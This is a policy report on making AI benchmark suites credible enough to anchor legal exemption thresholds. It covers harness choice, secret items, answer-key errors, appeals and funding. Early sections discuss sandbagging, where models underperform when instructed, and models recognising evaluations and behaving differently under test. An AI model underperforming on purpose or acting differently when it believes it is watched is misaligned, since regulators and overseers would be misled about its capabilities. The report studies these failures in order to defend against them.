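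These experiments show that a model can underperform convincingly when someone gives it an instruction or a reason to, but they don't show that it would do so unprompted in an ordinary test. This is reassuring about the models, but a dishonest developer could still easily obtain a low score if one sentence in a model's hidden instructions is enough to produce it. An evaluator should be suspicious if a model misses easy questions but answers harder ones on the same subject, or if its score jumps after very little further training.

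### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves differently under test has to recognise the test first. In 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its users don't share). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite this result and add that a model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

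Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each of 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study did not measure how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then behave differently.

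*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. When other researchers altered such internal signals, safety-related behaviour changed, which suggests that recognising a test can affect the score.

Evaluators can make some tests hard to recognise. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance when the UK AI Security Institute asked them to distinguish real coding sessions from ordinary coding tasks run in its test software. But two Claude models could pick out the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research when asked. The test software was realistic, so the models probably recognised those tests by their subject. This is a difficult problem for any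 test of hazardous capability, because ordinary users seldom ask for help with sabotage or nerve agents.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its score can be distorted in either direction. The model may refuse more often, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. It may also behave worse because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. This distortion shows up as a difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in similar situations that it takes to be real.

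### How much of this applies to legal thresholds

Nearly all the evidence on contamination, tuning and selective reporting comes from commercial benchmarks, where developers want high scores. Tests that decide a developer's legal duties have hardly been used. No developer ever claimed SB 1047's exemption, and apparently no attempt to rebut the EU's presumption has become public. The claim that developers would lower their scores to gain an exemption is therefore inferred from their incentives.

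The inference that these methods could also lower scores is strongest for selective reporting, because keeping only the lowest score biases the result just as keeping only the highest does. Tuning to the format is also easy to reverse. A developer could leave a model unfamiliar with a test's answer format, and the model would lose marks much as DeepSeek-R1 did by accident in the Joint Research Centre's trial. If a model cheated, the developer would only have to argue that every attempt to cheat should count as a failure.

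Contamination normally raises scores, so a developer seeking an exemption has no reason to cause it. But the developer could still benefit if the reference model was contaminated. Suppose the reference model scores 70, with 8 of those points coming from questions it had memorised, and a new model that has never seen the questions scores 66. The new model passes the comparison because it scores 4 points lower, although it is 4 points above the 62 that the reference model would have scored without memorisation.

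Laws, unlike leaderboards, can also impose penalties, which could make distortion less common. Meta faced only criticism and a change of rules after its Llama 4 entry, while a developer that misled a regulator could face a fine or lose its exemption. Such penalties would deter invented scores and hidden instructions to underperform, but not half-hearted testing that a developer reports accurately.

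## Keeping a benchmark suite credible

Whoever maintains a benchmark suite has to keep the test questions secret and correct errors in the answer key for as long as the law relies on the scores. Penalties can deter a developer from lying about a score, but they can't replace this work. The table lists the maintainer's tasks in the order they arise.

| Task | What it prevents | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
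|---|---|---|---|
| Define what the suite measures | High scores on something unrelated to the harm | Experts' time | Scores change but results on realistic tasks don't |
| Validate the items | Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses | Reviewers and human test-takers | Strong models fail items that weak ones pass |
| Hold some items back | Memorised answers | A second set of items | Public scores far above held-out ones |
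| Control custody | Leaks, including leaks during the test | Secure systems, and some untested models | Held-out scores catch up with public ones |
| Fix the harness | Settings chosen to raise or lower a score | Extra runs | A small change of settings moves the score a lot |
| Limit submissions | Reporting the best or worst of many runs | Slower feedback for developers | Scores shift back on fresh items |
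| Compare public and held-out scores | Undetected tuning to the public items | Two tests for each model | Gaps no larger than chance would produce |
| Correct errors | Right answers marked wrong | Rescoring old results | Good models all stop short of full marks |
| Retire or replace the suite | Ties near the maximum score | A new suite, linked to the old one | Nobody can rank the leading models |

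Official guidance covers only part of this work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, offers voluntary practices. The guide from NAAIMES does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. A regulator that wants its own suite will therefore learn more from existing ones. Two well-documented examples are ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Neither measures a hazardous capability, but a suite on biology or hacking would need the same upkeep.

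### Defining the measure and validating the items

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states precisely what its games test, which is whether a model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The score for each level divides a good human player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many moves earns 25%.

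The specification of a safety suite should be just as narrow. A developer can see what a test covers if it is described as "finding mistakes in written instructions for growing viruses" rather than "biology". The specification should also describe the wider group of tasks that the questions represent, because an attacker won't ask the exact questions in the test. In AI 800-3, NIST calls expected performance on this wider group "generalized accuracy". Its margin of error is larger than a plain score's because it allows for luck in the choice of questions, and a developer close to a legal threshold needs that allowance.

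To validate the games, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and tested 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Automated tests also checked that random moves would win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each attended one session, the basic fees totalled about $56,000 to $68,000, which is cheap for a test of this importance. A biology suite would cost far more per item because the testers would have to be biologists.

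More than 60 mathematicians helped write the unpublished problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, each with less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Other experts checked every problem, but a second review of a random sample found mistakes in about one in 20, an estimate that later proved much too low.

### Keeping items secret

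ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", meaning the foundation sends them to developers' servers when it tests their models. The other 55 are fully private and can be used only by a few partners, for an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the fully private set used in that year's competition as "theoretically free from leakage".

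Developers who cannot see a benchmark's secret questions can still train on millions of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark. The foundation therefore made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but also gives developers a poorer idea of the test they will face.

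Someone also has to control who sees the hidden items. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to keep no record of the semi-private games, and it turns off web search during tests so that a model can't reveal a game in a search query. These rules can leave an important model without a score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. A law that relies on a hidden test should treat such a model as untested, since otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by refusing the rule against keeping records.

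NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme reverses this arrangement. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on data that outsiders cannot see. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both the models and the data as controlled unclassified information. This keeps the questions safer, but a frontier developer may be unwilling to send anyone a copy of its most valuable model. Secured computers from which neither side could copy anything would reduce both risks, at a higher cost.

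FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for the test. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can read all 300 and the solutions to 250 of them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying.

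*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes an Epoch statement describing a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, and a regulator should require at least that. Withholding 50 solutions also gives less protection than it seems to, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch can check for this by comparing OpenAI's scores on the 50 problems with its scores on the other 250. But if a model solves about half of each group, the difference has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Only a gap of more than about 15 points would be hard to explain by chance, so the check could miss a sizeable advantage.

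### A safety suite with hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses hidden prompts to test AI safeguards. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, sends a chatbot prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models judge whether the answers break a written standard. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but the official grade is based on a hidden set. Most of the five grades, which range from poor to excellent, depend on how often the chatbot's answers break the standard compared with those of reference models.

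Hidden prompts stop a developer from training its model to refuse the exact requests in the test. But AILuminate tests a chatbot with its refusals in place, so a high grade isn't evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Even as a test of safeguards, its fixed prompts are only a minimum check. The suite would also need a separate test of harmless requests, since a chatbot that refused everything would get an excellent grade.

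### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with each run's cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

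| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With the adapter, even the lowest effort setting beat every result on the Standard harness, and the runs were cheaper.

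Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that the higher score better reflected real use because its own products use both settings.

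If a developer claims that its model is too weak to be regulated, the legal threshold should be applied to the 99.9% score, because anyone who uses the model, including a criminal, can use the better settings. If a law exempted models that scored below 80%, Astra would qualify by 17 points with the Standard harness, even though it solves almost everything with a cheaper setup.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, because both can use the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That mistake exaggerated a real lead, but it could also cause a regulator to exempt a stronger model. If a reference model scores 70% with an adapter and a new model scores 60% without one, the new model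 appears weaker, even though it might score 95% with its own adapter. A regulator should test both models in both harnesses and grant the exemption only if the new one scores lower in each.

A rule that used the highest score from any harness would go too far. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which does not measure a model's ability. Researchers at Duke University built a more general harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize excludes such specialised help from its official scores because it wants to measure general intelligence. A regulator, however, should allow specialised tools because an attacker could also build them. Their designers must not have seen the hidden items, and must freeze the tools before the test.

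The harness rules must also cover refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions, and some evaluators let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place. On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% with these substitute answers and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own scientific ability. A developer claiming that its model is weak in science would have to provide a version without the refusals.

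Time and token limits need the same care. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows each model a million tokens per problem but requires it to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A rule like this might have helped DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens in the Joint Research Centre's trial.

### Limiting attempts and comparing the two sets

ARC Prize publishes one run at each setting and does not let companies use its hidden games to develop their models. Limiting runs matters because repeated scores can reveal the answers. If a developer can see the questions as they reach its servers and receives an exact total after each attempt, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises. With 200 questions, it could learn most of the answer key in a few hundred attempts. An examiner can make this much slower by reporting only a pass or fail. A regulator could allow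 one scored run for each version of a model, and another only after a documented fault such as a server failure.

An examiner's stated limits also have to match its practice. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than that at retail prices. This harmed nobody, but a developer that lost an exemption could cite a similar mismatch in court.

The next check compares a model's scores on the public and hidden items. A much higher public score suggests that the developer tuned its model to the published items. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the hidden items have leaked. Both inferences require the examiner to know how hard the two sets are. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but describes them as harder in its current policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games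 and 7.8% officially, which fits the April description better, but one model's scores aren't enough to show which description is right.

The policy accepts submissions to ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11% on the 120 public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and describes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The gap of 3.2 points is just outside the tolerance, but if both sets had 120 tasks chosen at random from the same source, a system with this accuracy that was not tuned to the public tasks would miss the tolerance more than half the time. A gap this small is therefore weak evidence for or against tuning. A regulator could use it to decide which models to investigate, but should not reject a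 claim because of it.

### Correcting FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the results. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The second reviews in 2024 had found mistakes in only about 5% of their sample. Some of the later corrections may have been minor, but expert review evidently misses many errors when the problems take experts days to solve.

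Errors in the answer key usually make a capable model look weaker. Suppose a model can solve 90% of a set of problems, but the key is wrong for 42% of the problems. If the errors are spread evenly and correct answers are always marked wrong where the key is wrong, the model scores 0.9 × 0.58, or about 52%. The model would then wrongly qualify for an exemption meant for models that score below 60%. The developer would have no reason to complain, so the examiner has to look for errors that help developers as well as errors that hurt them.

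If the best models keep failing an item that weaker ones pass, the item may contain an error and should be rechecked. The statistical method from NIST can help find such items. A regulator should number each version of the suite and, after a correction, recalculate the scores behind past decisions. If a new score reverses a decision, the developer should have a fixed period to comply, because the developer relied on the regulator's original score.

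Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, also became obsolete quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Between those dates, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or about six of the 48 hidden problems.

The scores at the start and end of that rise come from different sets of problems, but errors in the original set explain little of the rise. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, of which Epoch later corrected 12 and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62%. But a starting score of about 5% means two or three correct answers, which would still be only about 10% of the other 31 problems.

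It is still unclear whether OpenAI had an advantage on the problems. Epoch acknowledges that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of FrontierMath, but Epoch's ownership statement sets out terms only for the original 300 problems, not for Tier 4. A regulator would need the Tier 4 terms before using the 97.6% as a reference score for other companies' models.

### Retiring and replacing a suite

ARC-AGI-3 had an even shorter useful life. The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness about six months later. ARC Prize plans a new benchmark roughly once a year, which would have been too slow here. If a legislature had named either suite in a statute, it would probably have had to amend the law before a court decided the first case under it.

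Whether a saturated suite must be dropped depends on the legal threshold. If the law compares a model with the most advanced ones, as EU law does, a suite on which they all score 98% is useless. The same suite may still work if the law exempts models well below the frontier, because a model that can solve only 5% of Tier 4 with good elicitation is still weak at mathematics, however well others do.

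The regulator should start writing the new suite while the old one still works, then run both on the same models for a few months. Suppose the old threshold was 60%, and models that score about 60% on the old suite score about 35% on the new one. The new threshold would then be 35%. This keeps the standard roughly constant, but it needs a fair number of models near the threshold. If there are only three, the regulator should set a lower threshold to allow for the uncertainty and offer more testing to models just above it.

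Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so there are no answers to leak yet. The problems are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Once a problem is solved, its answer can leak, and a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could make it much easier than intended. This approach would be hard to use in testing for weapons capabilities, because the regulator would be publishing a list of unsolved steps towards a weapon.

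### Fair notice when the questions are secret

A developer is entitled to know the rule a regulator will judge it by, but if the regulator publishes the test questions, developers can train on them. Professional examinations have long had the same problem. Candidates know the syllabus, the format and the pass mark, and can practise on old papers, but they don't see the questions in advance.

A regulator can publish almost everything else about its test, including the subjects and their weights, the harness, the treatment of refusals, the margin of error and the threshold. It can also publish a few sample items, but it is hard to choose samples that are fair to developers without being too useful for tuning. ARC Prize made its public games unlike the hidden ones to prevent tuning, but a developer that practised on unrepresentative samples could reasonably say that they had misled it. One solution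 is a private rehearsal, in which the examiner runs the model once on a separate hidden set and tells the developer only whether it scored well below, near or well above the threshold. A rehearsal uses up some of the questions, so the regulator would have to charge for it.

How much notice is fair also depends on the consequences of a high score. If the developer only has to start writing safety plans, and its duties begin after it receives the result, it loses little by not knowing the questions in advance. A fine for releasing a model before anyone had told the developer whether the model's score was over the threshold would be much harder to justify.

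Secret benchmark items need an outside check, even though keeping them secret without one would cost the least and be the hardest to game. Specialists wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath and still missed a great many errors. A developer that never sees the items can't find such errors itself.

A developer that disputes its score could appeal to a neutral examiner who does not work for the regulator, the suite's authors or any AI developer. The examiner would read the disputed items in private, re-mark the model's answers and check the harness for faults. They could then remove a bad item, recalculate the score or order a new test on reserve questions. The developer would receive a written decision that explained any faults without quoting the items. To limit leaks, the examiner could first check whether the alleged error would change the result, since correcting one question would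 not help a developer that missed the threshold by 20.

A private appeal is weak because the developer has to trust someone else's reading of evidence it can't see. Releasing the test items after the suite is retired lets the developer check that reading later. The time limit for challenging a decision should therefore run from the release, at least where the developer can show that a faulty item changed the outcome. Release is a poor remedy on its own, because the model may be off the market by then, but it does give the examiner a reason to be careful. Items that describe real steps towards a weapon should never become public, but an independent specialist could inspect them and publish the error rate.

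These measures work best together. Developers can learn what the law requires from a public specification, and secret items keep the score meaningful. The appeal corrects mistakes while they still matter, and the later release lets outsiders check the appeals. A regulator that can add only one measure to a public specification and secret items should choose the appeal, because a correction two years later does little for a company that has already lost its exemption.

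### Who could run the suite and who would pay

A government institute is the most natural owner of a suite with legal consequences. NIST describes its new programme as a neutral third party, and the programme accepts models in the order they arrive. But when it launched in July, it had only three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The tests concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, not dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and NIST doesn't endorse the products it tests. The programme would need more staff, a legal mandate and new tests before a threshold could depend on it.

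ARC Prize has more experience with frontier models and useful rules against conflicts of interest. It accepts donations from AI companies but publishes the donors' names and gives them no access to hidden games. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about it, and three academics review the testing policy, though not each result. ARC Prize can remove a manipulated score and ban the company responsible. However, it chooses which models to test and normally requires a commercial provider to earn more than $10 million a month. A regulator's examiner would have to test every developer that met the legal conditions.

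A consortium such as MLCommons can draw on its members' engineers, but those members include companies whose products it grades. Licensed verifiers could run the tests, but if each also wrote its own tests, developers would choose the verifier with the easiest ones. It would be better for a public body to own the questions and set the threshold, while independent organisations write new questions and run the tests under contract.

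Testing would cost far less than training a frontier model. If the regulator ran a new model and a reference model in two harnesses on ten benchmarks, at $25,000 per run (roughly what Astra's cost), the 40 runs would cost $1 million. That is 1% of the $100 million in computing costs that a model had to exceed to be covered by the final version of SB 1047. Writing and replacing the questions would add considerably to the total.

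Developers should pay for the benchmark suite, because their models make the tests necessary, but no developer should pay for its own result or own the questions. An annual levy on every covered developer, based on revenue, would achieve this. The regulator should collect the levy in advance, pay the contractors itself, and reserve part of the money for the next suite and for finding errors in the current one.
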